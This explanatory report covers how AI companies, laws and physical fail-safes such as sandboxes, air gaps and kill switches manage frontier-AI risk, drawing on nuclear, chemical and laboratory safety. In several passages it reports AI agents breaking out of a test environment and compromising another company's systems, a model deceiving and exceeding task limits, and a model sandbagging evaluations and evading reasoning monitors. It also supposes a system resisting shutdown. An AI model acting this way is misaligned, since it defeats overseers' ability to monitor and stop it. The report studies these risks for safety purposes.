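# Safety frameworks, company decisions, law and physical fail-safes as ways of managing advanced AI risk

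## What are the ways of keeping advanced AI safe, and how do they differ?

Advanced AI can cause serious harm in two broad ways. A person can misuse a capable model, or the model can act against its developers' intentions. Companies and governments have four tools for managing these risks. A company can adopt a written safety framework. Its leaders can decide, case by case, to hold a model back. A government can pass and enforce laws. Engineers can physically confine a system and build ways to shut it down in an emergency. Much of the public discussion in 2026 focused on emergency shutdown, called a "kill switch", partly because agents being tested at OpenAI had broken out of their test environment that July.

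### What the systems are and where they run

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A single general-purpose model can write text, produce computer code and operate software, whereas older AI programs each did one job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make a frontier model. In the first stage, pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections inside its network whenever it makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they don't. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

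Training produces a file of numbers, the connection strengths, which engineers call the model's weights. Much of the difficulty of controlling AI comes from this file. Almost no one can train a frontier model, but anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run it. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and they cannot recall those copies.

Inference is running a trained model to produce answers or actions. It usually happens in a data center, a building full of networked servers, which may belong to the developer or a cloud company. Customers can get GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, from OpenAI or through Amazon's cloud service AWS, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

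An agent is an AI model that takes actions with software tools over many steps, such as editing files, browsing the web or handing part of a job to another agent. An agent can do damage directly, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer does damage only if somebody acts on it. *The Law of Stop*, by the legal scholar Perez (2026), gives the examples of liquidating a portfolio and erasing a file system. An agent is also harder to locate than a chatbot, because its weights may be on a cloud company's servers while it uses a customer's passwords to act on a third party's website. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns responsibility for agents jointly to developers, deployers, cloud providers and open-source projects, because none of them can make an agent safe alone.

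### The four instruments

A **safety framework** is a developer's written policy linking tests of dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. The developer promises to strengthen its safeguards or halt if a model reaches a stated level of a dangerous capability, called a capability threshold.

OpenAI applied its framework to its coming model, Astra, in August 2026. Internal tests had not ruled out "critical" cyber capabilities, so the company paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI released the model on 3 September, and its *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that GPT-6 Astra had crossed the "critical" threshold. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without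 a person guiding each step. Crossing the threshold raised the conditions for releasing Astra but did not forbid it. In response, OpenAI isolated its development systems more strictly, encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored everything the model did, and added a test that a model must pass before staff may use it.

A **company decision** is a choice by a developer's leaders to train, release, restrict, pause or withdraw a model, whether or not a written policy requires it. Later that September, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained that the model had done poorly on tests of alignment, meaning its tendency to use its abilities as people intend (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). It deceived more than earlier models and was more likely to exceed the limits of a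 task. The decision was based more on how the model tended to behave than on what it could do. Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Leaders can also restrict who gets access to a model, as Anthropic did when it offered Claude Mythos only to approved organisations (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*).

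**Law** constrains companies from outside, through statutes, regulations and the orders of agencies and courts. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, was the first US state law aimed specifically at frontier AI. It requires large frontier developers to write, implement and publish a safety framework, according to the official digest hosted by CalMatters. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the law's other main provisions, including transparency reports, a channel for reporting critical safety incidents and whistleblower protection.

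**Physical containment with fail-safes** works on the machines and their connections. Containment means keeping a system and its weights within set physical and network limits. A mild version is a sandbox, a restricted computing environment in which a model is tested or run. An air gap is much stricter, because the computer system has no network connection to the outside world. A fail-safe is a design that goes to a safe state when a part fails or a signal is lost. In *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, 2026), Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research center at Berkeley, proposed a fail-safe in which each chip in a data center would need an authorised message every minute and would not operate without it. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation described a cruder method to Hall: "You literally unplug a cable." A company that controls its own servers can already cut their power or their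 network connection.

"Kill switch" covers any means of rapid emergency shutdown, from blocking an account to cutting a data center's power. In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) trace the idea to refineries and chemical plants, where automatic systems halt a process when conditions become hazardous. They point out that an AI system offers many places to intervene, each with its own owner, who may not be the model's developer. Some of these switches are purely software, so the fourth instrument, physical fail-safes, is not entirely physical.

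| Instrument | Who acts | When | What they must know first | What they act on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The developer's testing, safety and security staff | During training and before release, with monitoring during use | What the model can do, and whether the safeguards hold | Mostly software, plus staff procedures and the security of hardware |
| Company decision | Chief executive, board, or managers they appoint | At any point, from before training to an emergency | Test results and incident reports, and what a halt would cost | People: staff, customers, business partners |
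| Law | Legislatures, agencies, courts | Standing duties before release and during use; orders in an emergency | Enough evidence to justify the duty or order, and who is able to carry it out | People and companies, and machines only through them |
| Physical containment and fail-safes | Facility engineers, cloud operators, or an automatic device | Built before training or use; triggered in an emergency | For confinement, every route out; for shutdown, where the system is running | Hardware, power and networks, with some software controls |

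These methods differ most in what people need to know to use them. A safety framework depends on accurate capability tests, because a model whose abilities are underrated will not trigger the stronger safeguards. Operators can set up an air gap before anyone has tested the model. To shut a model down, they need to know where it is running, which capability tests do not show.

"Engineering" can refer to the first row of the table or the last. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), for example, lists measurable capability thresholds alongside kill switches built into chips, which are both engineering in the ordinary sense but have little else in common. From here on, "technical safeguards" means the tests, training methods, filters and monitors that a framework calls for. "Physical means" covers buildings, power, chips, cables and barriers between networks. "Engineering"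 on its own means both.

### Preventing, confining and stopping

Measures under all four instruments also differ in purpose, and a measure that serves one purpose well can be useless for the others. Preventing dangerous behavior means making a model less likely to attempt something harmful. Confining a system means limiting what it can reach if it does make an attempt. Stopping it means ending an activity already under way.

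Most alignment training is a form of prevention, and it reduces misaligned behavior without eliminating it. When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Confinement is meant to contain the misbehavior that remains. But a model behind an air gap keeps running, and people who use its output can carry a harmful result out of the building. Stopping a model does not confine it, because cutting the power ends inference on one set of servers but leaves the weights on disk. If someone has copied the weights, the copy can run elsewhere.

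The term "containment" can be confusing because it also refers to something people do after an AI system escapes. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses it for the first phase of incident response, which targets infrastructure the system depends on, such as electricity supply. The system may survive this phase as long as it can no longer operate freely, and a separate phase deals with neutralising it.

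The meaning of "loss of control" also varies. Bengio and colleagues use the phrase only for cases in which nobody has a clear path to regaining control, while the incident-management paper also includes cases in which regaining it is possible but extremely costly. The wider sense is more useful for comparing safeguards. In that sense, control is lost when human oversight no longer constrains an autonomous AI system, whether or not people could restore that oversight.

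In the July 2026 breakout, confinement failed, but a kind of stop worked. According to Perez, the agents compromised the infrastructure of another AI company, Hugging Face, whose own defenses ended the intrusion before anyone there knew where it came from.

Because any safeguard can fail, safety engineers prefer defense in depth, which means using several successive safeguards so that one failure does not lead to disaster. If each of three safeguards fails one time in ten, and the failures are unrelated, all three fail together one time in a thousand. This calculation does not hold when a single event or weakness can disable several safeguards at once, which is called a common-cause failure.

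GPT-6 Astra shows how this could happen with AI. The model writes out its reasoning before it acts, and OpenAI's monitors check that text for signs of trouble. OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor did and includes less incriminating material in it. In tests that pushed it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks. This evidence comes largely from cases where OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and in OpenAI's alignment tests overall, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than the older model. Even so, testing before release and monitoring after it are not independent safeguards, because the same skill weakens both.

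### Why the instruments depend on each other

Perez begins with an escalator accident at a transit station in Somerville, Massachusetts. Early on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of the escalator, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, but nobody pressed the marked stop button beside them until a transit employee arrived. McCluskey died ten days later. The hazard was easy to see, the button required no expertise, and anyone present had the authority to press it. An operator watching an AI agent will rarely have any of these advantages.

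The opposite problem, a decision with no suitable switch to carry it out, arose that June. On the 12th, the US government used export-control powers to order Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could shut the models off but had no means of sorting users by nationality, so it withdrew both from everyone, including people the order did not cover. Worldwide access to Fable 5 returned only on 1 July.

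Perez also looked for such gaps in a collection of AI incidents. In roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 he retained, he found no stop. Where a stop had been possible but nobody made one, the gap for informational, economic and societal harms was mostly legal or institutional, because no one had the authority. For physical harms and for agents, it was mostly technical. The proportions are rough, since two language models classified the incidents and deciding what could have stopped one takes some guesswork. Still, the split is plausible, and it suggests that neither better switches nor clearer authority would be enough alone.

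Feldgoise and colleagues note that before ordering an intervention in an AI incident, someone must work out where the incident originates, which intervention would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that control and how to reach them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out the case for simply switching a system off, which assumes that people can spot the danger in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a worse hazard. Much of this information has to come from monitoring that a company set up beforehand, often under its safety framework.

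Laws and written safety frameworks have the same dependence. SB 53 requires developers to have a framework but lets them write it themselves, so the law's effect depends partly on how good their own tests are. Those tests matter only if company leaders act on bad results. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", but Perez observes that such provisions rarely specify who may press it and when. A company that decides this for itself has reasons to hesitate, because it would lose money and fall behind competitors during a shutdown. Vermeer, who thinks a local cutoff is technically trivial, told Hall that even a company with a working switch would have little incentive to use it.

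## What do nuclear plants, chemical works and laboratories show about physical barriers?

Engineers at reactors, chemical plants and high-security laboratories have learned over decades of use how often physical barriers and emergency shutdown fail. The barriers have prevented a great deal of harm, but they fail together more often than designers tend to assume, and a manager's decision is often the cause.

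### Why barriers rank above rules

Safety professionals rank protective measures using the hierarchy of controls. *Hierarchy of Controls*, from NIOSH, the US research institute for workplace safety, lists five steps, from most to least effective. Elimination removes the hazard, as when a factory stops using a toxic chemical. Substitution replaces it with something safer, such as plant-based ink in place of solvent-based ink. Engineering controls put a barrier or a ventilation system between the hazard and the workers. Administrative controls are rules and routines, such as training, job rotation and limits on who may enter a room. Protective equipment, such as a respirator, comes last.

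The top three steps rank higher because they depend little on the behavior of the people they protect. A wall works just as well when staff are tired or in a hurry, which is when they are more likely to break a rule. NIOSH adds that the best engineering controls are part of the original design and are hard for users to tamper with. Elimination and substitution are also cheapest at the design stage and can be very hard to introduce later.

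The four instruments for managing AI risk roughly fit this order. Not training a dangerous model is elimination, whether a company decides this itself or a law requires it, and using a weaker model for the same job is substitution. An air gap is an engineering control. A safety framework is mostly an administrative control, because much of it consists of tests, approvals and access rules that staff have to follow, though it can also require barriers. The order ranks controls only by effectiveness, and elimination also gives up the benefits of the hazardous thing, which is why factories still use toxic chemicals.

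### Five levels of defense

Nuclear engineers use several of these measures at once. The standard account of how to combine them is *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency. It describes five levels of protection, arranged so that if one fails, the next takes over.

| Level | Aim | Main means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent failures and abnormal operation | Cautious design, high-quality construction and operation |
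| 2 | Detect failures and correct abnormal operation | Control and protection systems, surveillance |
| 3 | Control the accidents that designers planned for | Engineered safety features, accident procedures |
| 4 | Keep a severe accident from getting worse, and limit its effects | Additional equipment, accident management |
| 5 | Reduce the harm from a large radioactive release | Emergency response outside the plant |

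These levels protect a series of four physical barriers, from the fuel pellet to the containment building around the reactor. Prevention comes first because a plant becomes less predictable once it leaves its normal state, and measures for limiting damage are then less certain to work.

Two of the group's principles are stricter than just having backups. First, the levels must be independent, so that a failure at one does not weaken the next. Second, an operator may not keep running with one level missing just because the others remain. An AI company that followed the second principle could not use good alignment training to excuse an insecure sandbox.

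### How often a safety system fails when needed

In a chemical plant, much of the third level consists of safety instrumented systems, the automatic devices behind the refinery shutdowns that inspired the AI "kill switch". Rausand's *Reliability of Safety Systems* divides such a system into sensors, a computer that interprets their signals, and equipment that acts, such as valves or brakes. For example, a sensor measures the pressure in a tank, and the computer closes a valve if the pressure passes a set limit. The system must act whenever that happens, and only then. False alarms stop production, and frequent ones give operators a motive to bypass the system.

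The international standard IEC 61508 grades these systems by safety integrity level, or SIL. For a system needed no more than about once a year, the grade depends on the probability of failure on demand, meaning the chance that the system does not work when needed.

| Safety integrity level | Fails on demand | Factor by which it cuts the risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 |
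| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Systems that work more often or continuously are rated by dangerous failures per hour instead. For these systems, SIL 4 means fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours.

These probabilities depend heavily on testing. A valve that stands open for years can jam without anyone noticing, so engineers run proof tests, which operate the system to reveal hidden faults. Suppose a valve jams once in 50 years on average and engineers test it every year. On average, a jam stays hidden for about half a year until the next test, so the valve is out of action for about half a year in every 50. Its probability of failure on demand is therefore about 1 in 100. If engineers test the same valve only every five years, the probability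 rises to about 1 in 20. If nobody has ever tested an emergency switch, its probability of failure is unknown.

### When two barriers fail together

Suppose a dangerous event starts once in ten years, and either of two barriers can stop it. Each barrier fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, so harm occurs about once in 100,000 years.

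Now suppose that 10 percent of each barrier's failures come from a cause that disables both. That shared cause strikes with probability 0.001. The remaining failures, with probability 0.009 for each barrier, are still independent. The total is

0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) = 0.001081,

or about 1 in 925. Harm now occurs about once in 9,250 years, some eleven times as often. Put another way, an engineer who finds one barrier broken should put the chance that the other is broken too at 11 percent instead of 1 percent.

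Adding a third barrier of the same kind hardly helps if it is exposed to the same shared cause. All three then fail together about 1 time in 1,000, compared with 1 in a million if they were independent. In a lecture on dependent failures, Zio (2025) gives a more extreme case. Fifteen parallel components that each fail one time in five would, if independent, all fail together less than once in 10 billion times. But if they all draw on one power supply that fails 1 time in 100,000, the whole system fails at least that often.

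Engineers look for shared causes of failure by looking for similarities between safeguards. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* lists the usual ones: the same design, hardware, software, location, procedures, or installation and maintenance staff. For example, one technician can miscalibrate two seemingly separate pressure sensors, and if both measure through the same opening, one blockage stops both from measuring correctly.

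In the best figures from the oil and gas industry, failures share a common cause more often than the industry's handbook had assumed. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six installations. They recommended assuming that 11 to 20 percent of failures have a common cause, depending on the equipment, instead of the handbook's 5 to 7 percent. For shutdown valves, the share rose from 5 percent to 12 percent. Two such valves that each fail 1 time in 100 would then fail together about 1 time in 780, rather than 1 in 1,700. Some sites had no shared failures in certain types of equipment and others had very many, so an average may not describe any particular plant well.

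### Three reactor accidents

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water drained from the reactor. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators believed it had closed and cut back the water that the emergency system was supplying. About half the core melted. Some radioactive gas escaped, but the containment building, a thick concrete shell, kept most of the dangerous material inside. A presidential commission estimated that only 13 to 17 curies of radioactive iodine, a major health concern, were released.

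Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, had no containment building around it when it exploded on 26 April 1986. Tens of millions of curies of radioactive iodine escaped. Radiation sickness killed 28 plant workers and firefighters within months, and the authorities evacuated more than 100,000 people that year.

The containment building accounts for only part of the difference. A sudden power surge blew the Chernobyl reactor apart, which is more violent than a slow melt, and an American-style building might not have withstood it. The emergency shutdown also made matters worse, because the design of the control rods meant that they briefly increased the reaction as they entered the core, before they could slow it. Specialists had seen this effect at another Soviet plant in 1983, but the designers had not yet corrected it. The IAEA group drew organisational lessons from Chernobyl, including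 the need for effective regulation and a culture of safety.

The earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan off from the electricity grid. The running reactors stopped automatically and the emergency generators started, as designed. But a reactor keeps producing heat after it stops, and its pumps need power to carry that heat away. Less than an hour after the earthquake, a tsunami flooded the site. It was more than twice as high as the plant's designers had allowed for. Only one of the 13 emergency generators could still supply power, and three reactor cores melted. The generators were meant to back each other up, but the same wave could reach most of them or the electrical equipment that connected them.

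Fifteen years before the Fukushima accident, the IAEA's international advisory group had named flooding as a hazard that can cause an accident and disable the defenses against it at the same time. Engineers at the French power company EDF nevertheless concluded that Fukushima had confirmed the merits of defense in depth (Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud, 2017, in *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation*). EDF runs France's reactors and has an interest in that conclusion, but the advisory group reached a similar one. In the IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024), the group kept the five levels and asked for more independence between them and better ways to limit damage once prevention has failed.

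Fukushima also shows that shutting down a reactor is not enough to make it safe, because it still needs cooling. Many other machines are safe once they stop. A data center resembles these machines, but its backup generators are designed to keep the computers running and could interfere with a shutdown.

### Escapes from laboratories

Dangerous microbes resemble AI more closely than a reactor's contents do in one respect, because they can multiply after they escape. Laboratories that handle them use barriers such as sealed rooms, air filters and waste treatment, graded on four biosafety levels, of which level 4 is the strictest.

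*Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) counts 70 reported laboratory leaks between 1901 and 2024. People in the wider community fell ill in 56 of them, and 29 caused deaths. SARS, the respiratory disease that spread internationally in 2003, escaped from high-containment laboratories six times in 2003 and 2004. One escape was from a level 4 laboratory in Taiwan, where a scientist hurrying to catch a flight cleaned up a leaking waste bag without the proper protective equipment. Four were from one institute in Beijing, where a student who did not work with SARS or in the high-containment laboratory caught the virus. She infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected five more people.

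It is not known how that student caught the virus. According to official accounts, two earlier infections at the same institute happened after a researcher failed to kill the virus in a sample properly and then contaminated a microscope room. Walls and filters can't prevent this kind of release even when they work perfectly, because a person carries the hazard out believing it is harmless.

Other leaks went through barriers that staff had failed to maintain. At a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979, workers removed a clogged exhaust filter and nobody replaced it before the machines ran again. The anthrax that escaped killed 66 people by the official count. In Lanzhou, China, in 2019, a vaccine factory used expired disinfectant, and bacteria escaped in its waste gas. Health officials found 10,528 cases of brucellosis, a disease normally caught from livestock, among 68,571 people tested.

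In the best-documented failure of oversight, foot-and-mouth virus leaked in 2007 from a damaged drain at Pirbright, a site in England that housed a government-funded research institute and a vaccine manufacturer. Floodwater and vehicles carried contaminated mud toward nearby farms. The outbreak infected 278 animals, led to the culling of 1,578 and cost about £200 million. The site's managers had long known about the state of the drains.

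Defra, the agriculture ministry, regulated the site and was also a customer of it. It assigned less than half of one veterinary official's time to all the laboratories in the strictest category for animal diseases, according to the *Sixth Report* of the UK Parliament's Select Committee on Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills. Bill Callaghan, who reviewed the system for the government, concluded that an independent regulator would have made sure the drains worked. Defra officials accepted that regulation could improve but denied that it had caused the release, since the site's managers were responsible for safety. Both views may be right, because the managers had left the drain broken and Defra, the only body with the power to make them fix it, was badly placed to do so.

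Accident reports attribute most laboratory infections to people's mistakes, but they give an incomplete picture. Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, found reports of 309 infected people, eight deaths and 16 escapes. Procedural errors, such as poor training or the wrong protective equipment, accounted for 69 percent of the infections. But half of the infections were with one common type of salmonella, largely in teaching and clinical laboratories, and only three involved microbes in the most dangerous group. The true total is unknown because few countries require laboratories to report accidents, according to Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*.

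### When managers are the shared cause

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for the US space shuttle, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Two rubber rings sealed each joint in the boosters, the second as a backup for the first, and the engineers feared that the cold would stiffen them. NASA managers challenged the advice. Thiokol's managers then conferred without most of the engineers and reversed the recommendation, and the launch went ahead. A joint leaked, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

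The two rings are a clear case of common-cause failure, since the same cold air reached both. The engineers had recognised the danger in time, but NASA launched anyway. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission of inquiry, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

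In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson builds a general theory on cases of this kind. She argues that safety is a problem of control, and that the failure of parts is only one way to lose control. An operator, computer or regulator controlling a hazardous process needs a goal, a way to act and an accurate picture of the process, kept current by feedback. At Three Mile Island, the operators' picture was wrong because the light showed the command sent to the valve, and they thought it showed the valve's position.

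An accident can happen even when every part works as specified. NASA's Mars Polar Lander was lost in 1999, most probably because its software registered the jolt of the unfolding legs as a touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The sensors and the software had both worked as designed, so more reliable components would not have saved the lander.

Leveson's account of Bhopal shows most directly why the failure rates of separate barriers can't simply be multiplied. In December 1984, a pesticide plant in the Indian city released a cloud of methyl isocyanate that killed thousands of people. The plant had a refrigeration unit to keep the chemical cool, a scrubber to neutralize escaping gas and a flare tower to burn it. Managers had turned off the refrigeration months earlier, the flare tower was out of service awaiting a new pipe, and the scrubber was on standby.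 The plant was losing money, and years of cost-cutting had weakened all its defenses at once. Multiplying three separate failure rates would have missed this common cause and made the combination look close to impossible.

Her theory does not yield a failure rate, so an engineer choosing between one valve and two still needs the older methods. It also draws on accidents that have already happened, and after a disaster an investigator can nearly always find a bad decision by management. Plants that faced similar pressures but had no disaster get less study. Still, the laboratory record supports her main point. Dhawan and colleagues conclude that outbreaks rarely come from a single technical failure and usually involve both a lapse in the laboratory and weak oversight.

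AI companies therefore need to do more than hire better engineers to build the barrier. If the same executives set the budget for the sandbox, the deadline for the tests and the threshold for pressing the switch, commercial pressure can weaken all three at once, as it did with the safeguards at Bhopal.

### How far the comparison applies to AI

The most serious objection to these comparisons is that an AI agent can plan and a reactor cannot. The figure of 1 failure in 100 describes a barrier facing accidents unrelated to its flaws, but a capable agent trying to get out will concentrate on those flaws. Once it finds one that works, it may be able to use it every time. The agents that broke out of OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 showed that this is a practical concern. A system might also have its own reasons to avoid being turned off.

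The number of attempts also matters. The worked example assumed one dangerous event in ten years, but software could make a thousand attempts in a day. At that rate, two fully independent barriers that fail together 1 time in 10,000 would let an attempt through about every ten days.

Laboratories are a closer comparison to AI than reactors in one respect, because a virus can multiply, but a virus does not choose its route either. It also cannot reach a distant location within minutes, as copied model weights can. Quarantine, which contained most of the SARS escapes, depends on infected people moving slowly enough for officials to reach them.

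Failure rates are also harder to estimate for AI models than for valves. Valve data come from thousands of similar valves over many years, but OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months after GPT-6 Astra, and the older model's record may not apply to the newer one. Safety engineers already have this problem with far simpler programs. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) develops a way to estimate shared failures in the software of digital control systems, partly because too little operating data exists to measure them. Identical copies of a program contain the same mistakes, so running two copies adds little protection against them.

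Even nuclear engineers calculate, rather than measure, how often a core will melt, using measured failure rates for parts such as pumps and valves. The IAEA group gives a target for newer large plants of about one severely damaged core in 100,000 years of operation, and warns that much smaller figures would be difficult to validate. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima destroyed five cores in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, or one in 4,000. Those reactors were older designs, so this rate isn't a fair test of the target, but it is a reason to distrust very small calculated risks.

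A refinery also has a shutdown state that engineers worked out in advance, in which a given reading closes a given valve. Feldgoise and colleagues expect different AI incidents to need different switches. Blocking an account may stop a malicious customer, while an agent that has escaped without its developer's knowledge may require several organisations to take broader measures.

Barriers are still useful, because many accidents involve no planning by the machine. An employee grants an agent too much access, a test script points at a live system, or an agent misunderstands an instruction and deletes the wrong files. Isolation limits the damage in all these cases, even if nobody predicted the particular mistake. US laboratories offer a parallel. They filed 639 reports of possible releases of dangerous microbes and toxins between 2004 and 2010, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory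 escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. Eleven of those involved infections, and none led to a death or a second case. The failures stayed small, though luck and the nature of the microbes probably helped.

*Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026) notes that the risk from research on potential pandemic viruses is likely to be low at one facility in one year but much higher over many facilities and years. If 100 sites each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious escape per year, at least one escape within ten years would be more likely than not.

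The industrial failure rates apply to part of an AI facility. A circuit breaker in a data center is much the same device as one in a refinery, and engineers can test it on a schedule and state how often it will fail. They have no comparable figure for the sandbox software, or for the chance that someone will decide to open the breaker in time.

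## How do AI companies' safety frameworks work, and do they bind?

In a safety framework, a company tries to settle some of these decisions before it has a dangerous model. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed three months later, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three were voluntary at first. California and the European Union now give parts of them legal force, and New York is about to, but the companies still write most of the content.

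### From a named danger to a decision

The companies' frameworks follow much the same steps under different names. The risk that a model will help with cyberattacks is a useful example, because OpenAI's Astra model went through all of them in 2026.

The company first defines the harm it wants to prevent. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of AI capability that could cause such harm: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research. Cyber is included because a model that can break into well-defended systems could let a few people do damage that used to take a large, skilled team.

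The next step is to set a capability threshold, and OpenAI has two for cyber. A model is "High" if it removes a bottleneck that now limits attackers, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. The upper level, "Critical", mattered for Astra. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development, because theft of the weights or misbehavior by the model inside the company would already be dangerous. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI must also halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards for that level.

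Then the company tests the model. A test can show that a model has an ability but rarely that it lacks one, since a poor score may only mean that the testers prompted it badly. In an October 2024 review that is still online, Anthropic (2026) found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as giving the model several attempts or letting it reason in writing first. Companies therefore tend to ask whether they can rule an ability out. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded from tests only a few days old that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and it published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the next day.

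Safeguards come next, and some are aimed at customers who would misuse the model. In 2024 Anthropic planned four layers of safeguards, mainly against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse: checks on who gets access, automatic filters that read requests and answers as they happen, slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response when someone finds a way around the filters. The same layers can be used against cyberattacks, but filtering is harder there because a defender who wants to repair a flaw and an attacker who wants to exploit it start with the same question. Checking who is asking therefore matters more. Other safeguards protect against theft and against the model itself, including most of those OpenAI added for Astra, such as stricter isolation and encrypted copies.

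Once the safeguards are in place, staff judge the risk that remains. Anthropic does this in a Risk Report every three to six months. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, the chapter on misaligned models bases its argument on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that catastrophic harm from severe, unnoticed misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Claude, the company's own model, reviewed the assessment, and the chapter includes that review. Where a chemical engineer would expect a failure rate, Anthropic gives a reasoned judgment in words. This is probably all that anyone can honestly offer for now, but it is much harder for an outsider to check than a failure rate would be.

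The last step is a decision. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee can overrule the leadership. Astra went on sale less than four weeks after the August announcement.

### How the three frameworks differ

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, has no threshold for cyberattacks, so when Anthropic restricts a model because of its hacking ability, as it did with Claude Mythos, it does so outside the policy's thresholds. Google DeepMind does have a cyber threshold, one of what it calls Critical Capability Levels, and it sets alert levels below these to give warning before a model reaches them.

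| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version described | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3, September 2025 |
| Dangers with thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, with an exploratory approach to misalignment |
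| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and a separate trust must also approve if the case leans heavily on the risk from rivals | Leadership, advised by an internal group; a board committee can overrule | Internal governance bodies |
| What stops a model | A promise to delay in two scenarios that depend on competitors | No release of a High model without adequate safeguards; no further development of a Critical one until OpenAI has specified them | No release above a threshold until an internal body accepts the safety argument |

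The row on stopping a model shows the largest change since 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic committed, in the first version of its policy, to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic dropped this unconditional promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

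Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, in which case Anthropic must at least match them before continuing. Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind, which is when the commercial pressure to continue would be greatest. The company can still choose to pause. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

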